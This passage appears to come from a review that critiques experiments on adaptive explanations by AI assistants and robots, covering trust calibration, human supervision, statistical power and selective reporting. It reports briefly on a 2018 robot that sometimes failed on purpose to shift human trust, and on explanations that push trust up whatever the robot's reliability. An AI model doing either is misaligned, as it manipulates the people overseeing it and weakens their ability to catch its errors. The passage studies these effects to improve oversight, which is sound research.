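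Silva and colleagues write that *n* × *t* / *p* will be high for formats that more often lead to negative results. That is true in this example, but it can be false when the assistant has used some formats more than others, because the quantity also grows with the number of uses. Suppose someone has made 3 mistakes in 30 uses of sentences and 1 mistake in 5 uses of each of the other formats. Their mistake rate is 10% with sentences and 20% with the others. But *n* × *t* / *p* is 3.33 for sentences and 1.25 for the others, so the assistant chooses sentences with a probability of 0.20. As printed, the formula pushes the assistant back towards formats it has used less, even if they are worse.

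The formula gives one set of probabilities based on mistakes, *d*_T, and another based on preferences, *d*_P. The assistant combines them:

*d*_B = λ*d*_P + (1 − λ)*d*_T

The weight λ is meant to be high when the person is likely to turn the right way, so that the assistant follows their preferences when this is safe and otherwise uses whatever helps them avoid mistakes. λ depends on a neural network's prediction of which way the person will turn. It equals the probability of the most likely direction if that direction is correct, and 1 minus that probability if it is wrong.

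For example, someone who prefers images might have preference-based probabilities of 0.2 for sentences, 0.7 for images and 0.1 for trees. If the network assigns an 80% probability to this person turning the right way, λ is 0.8 and, using the mistake-based probabilities from the table, the chance of a sentence is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.56 ≈ 27%. If it assigns an 80% probability to a particular wrong turn, λ is 0.2 and the chance rises to 49%.

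This rule can also work against its purpose. Suppose the network gives a wrong direction a probability of 40% and each of the other two 30%. The person has only a 30% chance of turning the right way, but λ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so preferences count for more than mistakes. Setting λ to the probability of the correct direction would avoid this problem.

### Balanced selection against four alternatives

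In the second study, 60 people each made three trips with this balanced selection and three with one other strategy, in varying order. The other strategy was to choose the format at random, by preferences alone, or by mistakes alone, or to always use sentences. Silva and colleagues report that people accepted wrong advice significantly less often with balanced selection than with random selection (*p* = 0.03) or preferences alone (*p* = 0.02).

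These *p*-values match one-sided tests, so the table gives approximate two-sided values calculated from the published results. The test ranks people by how much their results differed between the two strategies and leaves out anyone whose results were the same. The third column shows the share of the rank total from people who accepted less wrong advice with balanced selection, which would be about half if the strategies did not differ. The last column shows how many people thought balanced selection met their preferences better or worse than the alternative, as inferred from the published statistics.

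| Alternative | People | Rank total favouring balanced selection | *p*, two-sided | Met preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random format | 12 | 25 of 28 | 0.07 | 6 better, 1 worse |
| Preferences alone | 12 | 21 of 21 | 0.04 | 4 better, 1 worse |
| Mistakes alone | 24 | 99 of 153 | 0.29 | 2 better, 7 worse |
| Always sentences | 12 | 8 of 28 | 0.34 | 2 better, 4 worse |

In a two-sided test, balanced selection has a significant advantage over selection by preferences alone, but not over random selection. The significant result depends on the six people whose results differed between the two methods, all of whom did better with balanced selection.

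Following preferences did surprisingly badly, given that most people in the first study preferred sentences and did well with them. One possible reason is that many people rarely said "no" to a format. If someone never says "no", the preference tally doesn't distinguish between formats, and the assistant would presumably choose one at random.

Following preferences did please people during the trips, when they said "yes" to more explanations than with balanced selection (*p* = 0.02). Afterwards, though, they didn't think it had met their preferences any better. Of the nine people who saw a difference between balanced selection and following mistakes alone, seven thought that following mistakes alone had met their preferences better, although that strategy ignored them. Silva and colleagues suggest that people cared more about making progress than about the format. Seven out of nine could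 easily be chance, but there is no evidence that taking preferences into account improved on following mistakes alone.

### The comparison with sentences

The comparison with sentences matters most for deciding whether to adapt explanations at all, because an assistant can beat random selection just by showing everyone fewer images. Balanced selection showed no sign of working better than always using sentences. People accepted slightly less wrong advice with sentences. Silva and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.87 for this comparison, but they used a one-sided test, which gives a high *p*-value when the results point in the opposite direction to the one tested. The number of extra steps people took to reach the destination was almost the same with both strategies.

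A non-significant difference doesn't show that two strategies are equally good, so Silva and colleagues go too far in concluding that balanced selection will not do worse than the best format in a new task. With 12 people, their study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual differences. To show equivalence, researchers would need to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 5 percentage points of wrong advice accepted, and then recruit enough participants to rule out anything larger. Silva and colleagues estimate that testing all their comparisons properly would take more than 240 people.

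A better argument for balanced selection is that designers often don't know which format is best for a new task, and an adaptive assistant can start work without a preliminary study. But the assistant has to show each new person bad formats to identify them as bad, whereas a preliminary study finds the best format once for everybody.

Tambwekar's dissertation describes a later comparison with a fixed explanation, using an AI adviser for the board game Risk. People whose adviser had adapted its explanations to their results did better in a test game than people given a fixed explanation, as did people who had chosen the type of explanation themselves, but neither difference quite reached significance (*p* = 0.07 and 0.06). The fixed explanation was a diagram of the adviser's entire decision process, while the other two groups saw one of four different types at a time, so the content may have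 mattered more than the adaptation. The test game also measured how well people had learned to play, not how well they supervised the adviser.

### Differences from real supervision

Silva and colleagues wrote all the explanations by hand so the quality of existing explanation software wouldn't affect the results. This also made errors unusually easy to detect, because every wrong suggestion came with a clue and people knew what to look for. A real robot's explanation may look sensible even when its decision is wrong, and changing the format won't add a clue missing from the content.

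The assistant also needed the correct direction to set λ. A real robot with that information would suggest it to the person. Counting mistakes is more realistic, because a car can often detect after a wrong turn that the road is blocked.

Most participants were university students, and the clock stopped while they made each decision, so the extra time they needed for trees carried no penalty. The supervisor of a firefighting robot might miss something else while reading a tree.

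Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire after using each strategy, but Silva and colleagues report no results from it. So we can't tell whether the people who accepted wrong advice less often trusted the assistant less, or trusted it just as much but checked it more carefully.

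## Can adaptation correct misplaced trust, or does it only raise trust?

Adaptive explanations can help people who trust an AI assistant too much as well as people who trust it too little. In the main experiment that found this, people rated their trust after every decision, and the assistant gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. No one appears to have repeated the result with robots. In the closest robot experiment, people made their best decisions with a fixed display, and the adaptive versions only made them faster but less accurate.

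### When raising trust does harm

One of the 2023 RescueBots explained more whenever it estimated that trust had fallen. That rule pushes trust up whether or not the robot is trustworthy.

Suppose a supervisor is right 75% of the time when deciding alone, and accepts 40% of a robot's decisions. The robot detects low trust and explains more, so the supervisor accepts 80%, but the extra explanations don't help the supervisor tell right decisions from wrong ones.

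| How often the robot is right | Right decisions when accepting 40% | Right decisions when accepting 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 87% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% |

The extra explanations add 6 percentage points with the reliable robot and subtract 10 with the unreliable one. To calibrate trust, a rule needs estimates of how much the supervisor trusts the robot and how likely the robot is to be right. It can then give reasons for the robot's decision when trust is too low and reasons to doubt it when trust is too high.

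Some explanations can raise or lower trust without a rule for adapting them. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a factory robot that tells people it places items correctly 90% of the time. This would raise the trust of someone who expected 70% and lower the trust of someone who expected 100%.

Robot researchers often treat higher trust as a success. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), a study of a mobile robot with 30 participants, presents a 16.7% rise in trust as an improvement, but the rise is an improvement only if people had trusted the robot too little. The same problem arises when a robot tries to repair trust after a mistake. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot delivers medicine successfully 75% of the time and responds to failures with a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. People should lose some trust in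 a robot that fails a quarter of the time, so the response that restores the most trust may not be the best one.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that maximising trust did not always produce the best team performance. Its robot planned to maximise team performance instead, and sometimes failed on purpose to adjust how much people trusted it.

### An assistant that argues for and against its own advice

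In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested a rule for both raising and lowering trust. Each participant solved 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the assistant's answer and stated confidence, and made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

| Task | People per condition | Right without help | Assistant right |
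|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, assistant's confidence accurate | 30 graduates | 67% | 71% |
| Science questions, assistant overconfident | 30 graduates | 67% | 64% |
| Medical diagnoses, assistant's confidence accurate | 20 doctors | 74% | 71% |

The analysis covers only problems on which the person's first answer differed from the assistant's.

Doctors' trust in the assistant strongly affected both over-reliance and under-reliance. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

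When trust was below 5, the adaptive assistant added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For example, it might diagnose laryngitis but point out that pain in one tonsil could suggest a different infection. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote these texts in advance, including convincing arguments for wrong answers.

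The table compares these explanations with an assistant that gave only its answer and confidence. The ranges cover the three tasks.

| | Supporting reasons at low trust | Reasons for doubt at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main error targeted | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance added together | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Final accuracy | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

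The middle row matters most for judging whether adaptation only raises trust. It shows that the total of under-reliance and over-reliance fell. If the supporting reasons had simply made people accept everything, over-reliance would have risen as under-reliance fell. Most of the improvements at low trust and all of those at high trust were statistically significant.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested an assistant that used both kinds of explanation, in the two tasks where the assistant's confidence was accurate. It produced higher accuracy and less inappropriate reliance than an assistant that used either kind alone.

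The result held with a real language model, Llama 3.1, which answered the science questions and gave its own reasons. With 30 people per condition, under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. Accuracy when trust was low or high rose from 58% to 68%.

Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. When participants saw a supporting explanation, they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation improved decisions when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was "thinking" before its advice did not help.

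### Why explaining every time worked less well

Other participants saw the explanations with every problem, regardless of their trust. When their trust was low, they saw the same supporting explanations as the adaptive group but benefited less. Constant supporting explanations reduced the doctors' accuracy. In the science task with accurate confidence, they increased under-reliance when trust was low, although they should have reduced it.

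Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw too many misleading explanations and stopped believing them. An assistant that is wrong 29% of the time will argue for a wrong answer on about nine of 30 problems, and these participants found out each time. Always giving reasons for doubt was also less useful than giving them adaptively. With the overconfident assistant, people whose trust was high did worse when they always saw reasons for doubt than when they saw no explanation, perhaps because they had stopped reading closely.

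If this is right, explaining less often makes each explanation more effective, which is a stronger reason to adapt than saving time. But a robot could also explain less often without tracking trust, for instance by explaining at random moments. The experiment had no random baseline, so it can't separate the benefit of explaining at the right moments from the benefit of explaining rarely.

Part of the increase in under-reliance may also come from explanations changing who has low trust. Suppose ten people would distrust the assistant if it gave no explanations. Six of them would reject 50% of its correct advice and four would reject 80%, for an average of 62%. If constant explanations raise the trust of the first six, only the other four still have low trust. Under-reliance at low trust then rises from 62% to 80%, even though nobody rejects more correct advice than before.

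The adaptive assistant's results at low trust could have the same problem. The results over all problems mostly avoid it, and adaptive explanations looked better there too. However, Srinivasan and Thomason did not test those results for significance, and their tests at low and high trust compared adaptive explanations with no explanations, not with constant ones. When they averaged the results for each person instead, fewer than ten people in most conditions had made enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to be included. The advantage over constant explanations is therefore promising but uncertain.

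### How much of this would work with a robot?

A supervisor can't stop to rate their trust after every decision in a burning building. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from what happened during the task instead. One of their methods updates its estimate after each piece of advice:

new estimate = *r* × outcome + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how quickly the estimate changes. If *r* is 0.3 and the estimate starts at 0, two right answers raise it to 0.51, and one wrong answer then drops it to 0.06.

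None of the methods estimated trust well. On new participants, their estimates correlated with reported trust at 0.25 to 0.51. The best F1 score for detecting low or high trust was 0.5, which a method would get if, for example, it missed half of the moments of low trust and half of its alarms were false. A robot that relied on such a method would often give supporting reasons to people who already trusted it enough.

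The rule also doesn't estimate how likely the assistant is to be right, which calibration requires. Its trust thresholds stay at 5 and 8 regardless. They suited an assistant that was right about two-thirds of the time, but a trust rating of 9 might be reasonable for one that was right 95% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest adapting to whether trust matches the assistant's reliability.

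Supervising a robot differs from these tasks in other ways. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, and they learned the right answer immediately afterwards. Someone supervising a robot such as Brutus can seldom do either. Participants also had only one problem at a time. The link between extreme trust and poor reliance may well hold for robots too, but a 15-second wait could be dangerous when a fire is spreading.

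### Warning people who rely on a drone too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had already tested a rule that used the machine's reliability. They define over-trust as expecting the machine to do better than you would when it will actually do worse, and under-trust as the reverse. Someone's choice to use the machine implies that they expect it to do better, so the system doesn't need to measure trust directly.

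Participants inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. During the storm, some participants also received a warning if they chose automatic inspection for at least the second time in three checkpoints. The most effective warning was a sentence saying that the choice might not be a good idea.

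| During the storm | No warning | Written warning |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected the road themselves | 22% | 63% |
| Ability to tell potholes from sound road (*d*′) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Correct inspections | 60% | 72% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups in the experiment, which also tested a warning sign, a sound and a cartoon drone. But the 12-percentage-point gain in accuracy is about what we would expect from the change in behaviour. People who inspected the road themselves were right about 88% of the time. If 41% of inspections switch from a method that is right 50% of the time to one that is right 88% of the time, accuracy should rise by about 16 percentage points.

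So a timely warning can reduce misplaced trust when a constant display of reliability doesn't. Without warnings, people barely changed their behaviour when the storm began, even though the indicator showed that reliability had dropped. But the warning also told people more directly what to do, and no group received it at every checkpoint, so its wording may have mattered more than its timing.

The evidence is also limited because only 116 of the 194 people who started finished enough inspections to count, leaving groups of 18 to 29 people. The system could time its warnings because the researchers controlled the weather and had designed the pictures to be easy enough for people to judge. A real drone would have to estimate both its own reliability and the person's. The cues also warned people without giving reasons, so they show that timing a message to a person's trust can work, but not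 that timing an explanation does.

### Robots that respond to estimated trust

The closest test with a robot is *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020). It used a reconnaissance game much like Wang and colleagues', with a simulated scout robot that was right 70% of the time. Players chose between light armour, in which a search took 3 seconds, and heavy armour, in which it took 7. Meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds.

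The robot had three levels of transparency. At the lowest, it gave only its finding and a recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected, and the highest added seven thermal images from inside the building.

Without the images, players should have ignored the robot whenever it reported no gunmen. Half of the buildings had gunmen, so gunmen were present 30% of the time when the robot reported none. Players would then lose an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds with light armour, but only 7 with heavy armour. Players didn't know how often the robot was wrong, but the images let them check for themselves.

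Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to build a model that estimated trust from whether players followed the robot, and workload from how quickly they responded. They then tested three adaptive robots with another 197 people. The two that put most weight on correct decisions showed the images when the model was nearly certain that trust was high, the opposite of what the 2023 RescueBot did.

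Players made the best decisions when the robot always showed the images, but they took longer. The adaptive robots fell between the highest and lowest fixed levels on both accuracy and speed. One of them led to better but slower decisions than the fixed middle level. Akash and colleagues see adaptation as a useful way to balance accuracy against speed. But a robot that showed the images for a random half of the buildings would probably also have fallen in between, so the results don't show that tracking trust helped.

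The trust estimate may also have added little, because it was almost the same as whether the person had followed the latest recommendation. In the model, people with high trust followed the robot 98% of the time, and people with low trust rejected its recommendation more than 99% of the time.

The model provides evidence that explaining more can lower trust. In three of the four situations it covered, the thermal images were more likely than the other displays to move people from high trust to low trust. Players could see from the images when the robot was wrong, which they could not do from persuasive reasons alone.

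A robot can also respond to trust by changing what it does. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *When To Seek Help*, studied a simulated robot that picked objects off shelves while a person supervised. The team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, gained 1 if it asked for help, and gained nothing if the supervisor interrupted. If the robot succeeds with probability *p* and the supervisor interrupts with probability *q*, an attempt is worth on average

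(1 − *q*) × (3*p* − 4(1 − *p*)) = (1 − *q*)(7*p* − 4)

If the supervisor never interrupts, the robot should try alone when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. But suppose the robot has a 90% chance of success and the supervisor trusts it so little that they interrupt 60% of the time. An attempt is then worth only 0.4 × 2.3 = 0.92 points, so asking for help is slightly better. This calculation covers only the immediate points, while the robot's actual policy also accounted for how its actions would affect trust later.

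Mangalindan and colleagues found that the robot that estimated trust did better than the best version that ignored it. They also found that asking for help with difficult objects could increase trust. Their robot used both estimates needed for calibration, but it adapted its requests for help, not its explanations.

A machine's estimate of its own reliability may matter as much as its estimate of a person's trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time and asked people for help when an error seemed likely. One was much better at detecting its own errors. In the first round, eight participants missed an average of 2.4 errors in 50 images with that classifier and 4.8 with the other. They also took over unnecessarily less than half as often with the better classifier, and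 trusted it about 34% more. A second round with eight more people, in which the classifiers used predicted trust, gave similar results. Both classifiers were adaptive, so the study can't show whether adapting is better than a fixed rule.

### A robot may persuade people more than a computer

A robot's physical presence may make its explanations more persuasive. In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant with advice from a computer or from iCub, a childlike humanoid robot that sat beside them. They chose an action, could ask what the adviser would do and why, and then made a final decision.

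The adviser used a decision tree. Its fixed explanations gave the most important reading it had not yet mentioned, while its adaptive explanations gave the reading that explained why its choice differed from the person's. For example, if someone wanted to move the control rods and the adviser recommended adding water, the adaptive explanation might be that the water level was dangerously low.

After adaptive explanations, people followed the robot 65% of the time and the computer 47% of the time. The published *p*-value is 0.038, but recalculating it from the published averages and standard errors gives about 0.06. Each of these groups had only about 11 people. The computer group took part in Germany and the robot group in Italy, so the difference could also reflect the setting or the participants. Matarese and colleagues conclude that the robot was more persuasive with adaptive explanations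 than with fixed ones, but they don't report a significance test for that comparison.

Adaptive explanations were more persuasive than fixed ones, but people learned no more from them. In the final test, a group that had practised without any adviser did significantly better than the group that received adaptive explanations from the robot. The group without an adviser had made more mistakes during practice, which may be how they learned.

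The adviser was an expert, so following it was usually sensible, and the experiment can't show whether the robot would have caused more over-reliance. But a supervisor about to override a robot might hear the same kind of explanation, one that responds to the supervisor's own alternative. It could prevent an unnecessary override if the robot is right, but it could also discourage a necessary one if the robot is wrong, especially if the robot is in the room. Tests on a screen, including all the firefighting experiments, may therefore underestimate how strongly a physical robot's explanations influence its supervisor.

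## How do the null results fit with the positive ones?

The experiments conflict less than they seem to. Adaptive explanations improved people's ratings mainly when compared with random explanations, which a robot can beat just by avoiding bad forms of explanation. Researchers found no clear benefit over good fixed explanations, but most of these experiments were too small to rule one out. Chance and selective reporting probably account for some of the remaining conflict.

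### What "no significant difference" means

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The probability of detecting an effect of a given size is the experiment's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people, where 1.96 comes from the 0.05 level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect size therefore quadruples the number of people needed.

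| True effect (*d*) | People per group for 80% power | Power with 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 34% |
| 0.3 | about 175 | 15% |
| 0.2 | about 395 | 9% |

Ibanez had 20 people per group, so the study could reliably detect only very large effects. If shorter messages really changed trust by 0.3 standard deviations, about six in seven studies of this size would fail to detect it.

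Such small samples are common in robot research. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, looked at 68 papers with human experiments from two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020. Only five reported a power analysis. Bartlett and colleagues want researchers to report the power of their studies and word their conclusions accordingly. They don't object to small studies in themselves, since some kinds of participants are hard to recruit.

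### What the firefighting study can rule out

A confidence interval is more informative than "not significant" because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For capacity trust, the pooled standard deviation in Ibanez's study is √((0.755² + 0.788²) / 2) = 0.77, so *d* is 0.154 / 0.77 = 0.20. The standard error of the difference is 0.77 × √(2/20) = 0.24, and the 95% interval is 0.15 ± 2.02 × 0.24. The same method gives the other rows.

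| Measure | Adaptive minus fixed | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust (0 to 7) | +0.15 | 0.20 | −0.34 to +0.65 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | +0.42 | 0.31 | −0.45 to +1.28 |
| Explanation satisfaction (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.47 to +0.34 |
| Disagreement rate (percentage points) | −3.2 | −0.42 | −8.0 to +1.7 |

The intervals for moral trust and disagreement are rough because those scores were far from normally distributed.

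These ranges are wide. In the larger firefighting experiment, the big difference in autonomy between the two robots changed moral trust by 0.37 points, and Ibanez's interval for moral trust includes effects of that size in either direction. So we can't tell from Ibanez's study whether shortening the messages affects moral trust as much as that difference in autonomy did, or not at all.

The intervals are more useful for ruling out harm. Shorter messages are supposed to save effort, so they can be worthwhile without raising trust, as long as they don't lower it much. A fall in capacity trust of more than about a third of a point is unlikely. That is mildly reassuring about trust, but supervisors who trust Brutus as much as before could still catch fewer errors.

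### Showing that two explanations are equally good

Ibanez suggests that the two kinds of explanation may be equally effective. Testing this requires an equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then run a test in each direction, and in both they must be able to reject a true difference at least as large as the margin. With the usual 0.05 level for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

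In Ibanez's study, the 90% interval for the difference in capacity trust between the two versions runs from −0.26 to +0.57. This result would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points and pass one with a margin of 0.6. But a margin chosen after seeing the interval can't establish equivalence, and even 0.5 looks wide when a large change in autonomy moved moral trust by only 0.37. A test with a margin of 0.25 would need about 165 people per group for 80% power, assuming the true difference is zero.

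For supervision, the margin should be based on errors. In the larger firefighting experiment, people took back 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot should have handed over, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If that variation is typical, showing that adaptive explanations change this share by less than 10 points would take about 155 people per group, and showing a change of less than 5 points would take about 620.

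Researchers would need fewer participants if each person supervised the robot with both versions of the explanations. If people's two scores correlated at 0.5, 78 participants would be enough for the 10-point margin, instead of 310. However, this design suits some adaptive explanations better than others. Someone who has already spent 15 minutes with Brutus's full messages no longer needs the shrinking version's introduction, so a second session with that version wouldn't test it fairly.

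### Too few overrides to compare

Another problem with the disagreement rate in Ibanez's study is a floor effect, meaning the rate was already so close to its lowest possible value that it could hardly fall. It was 6% with fixed explanations, so adaptive ones could lower it by 6 points at most, and most individual supervisors were already at zero.

About 27 of the 40 supervisors in Ibanez's study seem to have had the same disagreement rate, presumably zero, so the comparison of overrides depends on roughly 13 people. We estimated this from the published rank test. Tied scores reduce the test's variance, and about that many tied supervisors would make the reported statistic (*W* = 235.5) consistent with its *p*-value (0.2545).

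Recruiting more people for the same task would be inefficient, since two in three would probably add another zero to the data. Even if the robot made more mistakes, a study would need about 140 people per group to detect a rise from 27% to 37% in the share of errors that people correct, given the variation in the larger experiment.

### How many significant results should we expect by chance?

The five student theses on Brutus each compared two versions of the robot on four outcomes, which makes 20 comparisons. Suppose that none of the explanations had any effect. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be

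1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

and the average number would be one. Taking the published figures at face value, two of the 20 differences would count as significant: the higher capacity trust with contrastive explanations and with Pietroianu's text. Two or more would occur by chance 26% of the time, so this is weak evidence that any of the explanations worked.

The tests weren't independent, though, because at least four of the theses almost certainly shared a baseline group. With five comparisons on one outcome, the chance of at least one false positive would be 23% if each comparison had its own baseline group, and about 18% if all five shared one. But sharing would raise the chance of two or more from about 2% to 5%, because one unusual baseline group can make several explanations look effective at once. The four outcomes also came from the same people, and someone who thinks Brutus is competent will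 often like its explanations too. The 64% is therefore too high, but the average number of false positives is still one.

Silva and colleagues also ran 20 tests in their second study, comparing balanced selection with four alternatives on five outcomes. Five of the published *p*-values are below 0.05, which would be very unlikely if nothing had an effect and the tests were independent. However, four of the five match one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, only two would be significant, and one of those favours following people's preferences over balancing them with performance. The other three would be below 0.08, so some of those effects may well be real, but it isn't possible to tell reliably from this study which ones.

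### Why significant effects in small studies are often too large

Small studies can miss real effects and tend to exaggerate those they detect. Averages vary more in small groups, as Bartlett and colleagues explain, so a significant result often reflects a real effect enlarged by chance.

The 2023 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues had 15 people per group. With a *t*-test, a difference between two groups of that size is significant only if the observed *d* is at least 0.75. If the true effect of adapting explanations were 0.3, an accurate estimate of it would therefore not be significant. About 12% of experiments this size would show a significant benefit, and their estimates would average about 0.9, three times the true effect.

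Verhagen and colleagues published effect sizes of 0.84, 0.86 and 1.08. The true effects are probably smaller, though not necessarily small. The harm they found, a lower score when explanations were adapted to performance, is probably smaller than reported too.

### Does the baseline explain the conflict?

The table groups the main comparisons by baseline. It leaves out the drone that warned people during a storm, because its warnings gave no reasons.

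| Experiment | People | Trigger | Baseline | Effect on ratings | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RescueBot giving each reason once | 72 in four groups | Reasons already given; time left | Fixed: reasons every time | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Brutus shortening its messages | 40 in two groups | Number of past occurrences | Fixed: full message | No clear difference | No clear difference |
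| Self-driving car choosing a format | 12, using both versions | Preferences and mistakes | Fixed: sentences | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Scout robot choosing a display | 197 | Estimated trust and workload | Fixed: three levels of detail | Trust estimated from behaviour | Between the lowest and highest levels on accuracy and speed |
| Self-driving car choosing a format | 12, using both versions | Preferences and mistakes | Random format | Met preferences better (two-sided *p* = 0.07) | Less wrong advice accepted (two-sided *p* = 0.07) |
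| RescueBot with user models | 60 in four groups | Trust, workload or performance | Random amount | Higher trust in two versions; higher satisfaction in one | Lower score in one version |
| Search robot advising a team leader | 46 in two groups | Whether the robot acts, gives advice or asks for it | Random type | Higher trust, understanding and satisfaction | Advice followed less; no more survivors saved |
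| AI assistant for science questions and diagnoses | 20–30 per condition | Reported trust | No explanation | Trust served as the trigger | Fewer reliance errors at low and high trust |

Ratings improved, at least weakly, in all three comparisons with a random baseline, but in none of the three fixed-baseline comparisons that measured them. This pattern comes from few experiments, and we noticed it after seeing the results.

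One study can also find a significant result and another a non-significant one only by chance. The effect on trust was 0.74 for the team leaders, whose robot was compared with a random one, and 0.20 for Brutus, whose baseline was fixed. These effects differ by 0.54, with a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 1.4. Because this interval includes zero, the trust results alone don't establish that the baseline made a difference.

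The experiments differ in what the robots adapted to, as well as in their baselines. Brutus, and the RescueBot that gave each reason only once, adapted to what they had already explained. The RescueBots compared with random explanations mostly adapted to estimates about the person. Perhaps explanations help when they adapt to the person but not when they adapt to past explanations, whatever the baseline.

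The self-driving car study separates these possibilities best because Silva and colleagues compared one adaptive method with both kinds of baseline in the same task. The method did better against random formats (25 of 28 in the rank total) than against sentences (8 of 28), and a rough test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.05. With only 14 people, the test is hardly conclusive, but it is the most direct evidence that the baseline matters. The scout robot also tracked the person and still didn't clearly beat the best fixed display.

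### Are the gains only in ratings?

In the comparisons with random explanations, people's ratings improved more consistently than their behaviour, perhaps partly because behaviour is harder to measure precisely. For example, the 95% interval for the effect of adaptive explanations on the share of survivors that team leaders saved runs from about −2.5 to +6.2 percentage points. With 21 survivors to find, that is between half a survivor fewer and 1.3 more. Saving one more person would matter in a real rescue, so this experiment doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit from adapting the explanations.

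But low precision can't explain every gap between ratings and behaviour. When RescueBot adapted to performance, satisfaction rose significantly and the score fell significantly. People also trusted the team-leader robot more but followed its advice less. Higher ratings are therefore poor evidence of better supervision, even when the ratings are reliable.

*Adjust for Trust* is the main exception to the pattern, because its adaptive explanations clearly improved people's decisions. But its significance tests compared the adaptive assistant only with one that gave no explanation, so the improvement doesn't contradict the null results from comparisons with fixed explanations.

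The study was also better suited to detecting changes in behaviour. The assistant was wrong about a third of the time, so there were plenty of errors to catch, and each participant made 30 decisions. Several decisions from one person are worth less than the same number from different people, but more than a single one. If *m* decisions per person correlate at *ρ*, then *N* decisions in total are worth about

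*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For example, 30 people who each make 10 relevant decisions, with a correlation of 0.1, provide as much information as about 158 independent decisions. Most of Brutus's supervisors, by contrast, never overrode it.

The adaptation also differed. The assistant used people's own reports of their trust, while RescueBot had to estimate it. The assistant also gave people new information, such as a reason its answer might be wrong, whereas Brutus only removed words. The success of this rule therefore doesn't imply that shortening messages or choosing between formats would show a benefit in a large enough study.

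The results with the Risk adviser and with the humanoid robot in the power-plant simulation also leaned towards adaptive explanations over fixed ones, but no significant difference has been published for either comparison.

### Which results reach readers

Publication bias may explain some of the conflict. Students at Delft have to submit a thesis whatever they find, and the university puts theses online. Researchers may be less inclined to write up a null result for a journal or conference, and reviewers may be less inclined to accept it.

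This could make the results seem to conflict when they don't. Suppose again that the true effect is 0.3 and that every study has 15 people per group. The average effect reported in theses would be about 0.3, and most of their results would be non-significant. If conferences accepted only papers that found significant benefits, the average in those papers would be about 0.9. A reader might then look for some difference between the robots to explain why the papers found a benefit and most theses didn't, even though the true effect was the same in every study.

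The record doesn't clearly show that positive results were more likely to be published. The team-leader study is a thesis with positive results, while the 2022 RescueBot paper appeared in a journal despite finding almost no difference between adaptive and full explanations. Silva and colleagues also published their null result from the comparison with sentences. There are too few comparisons to test statistically for missing studies.

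Selective reporting within a paper is easier to see. In the three-page abstract on their 2023 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues say that they report only significant results. They give figures for four of the 15 comparisons between adaptive and random explanations. An average of the published effects would leave out the other 11, including any that were close to zero or in the opposite direction. The students' theses on the same experiment give some of the missing figures.
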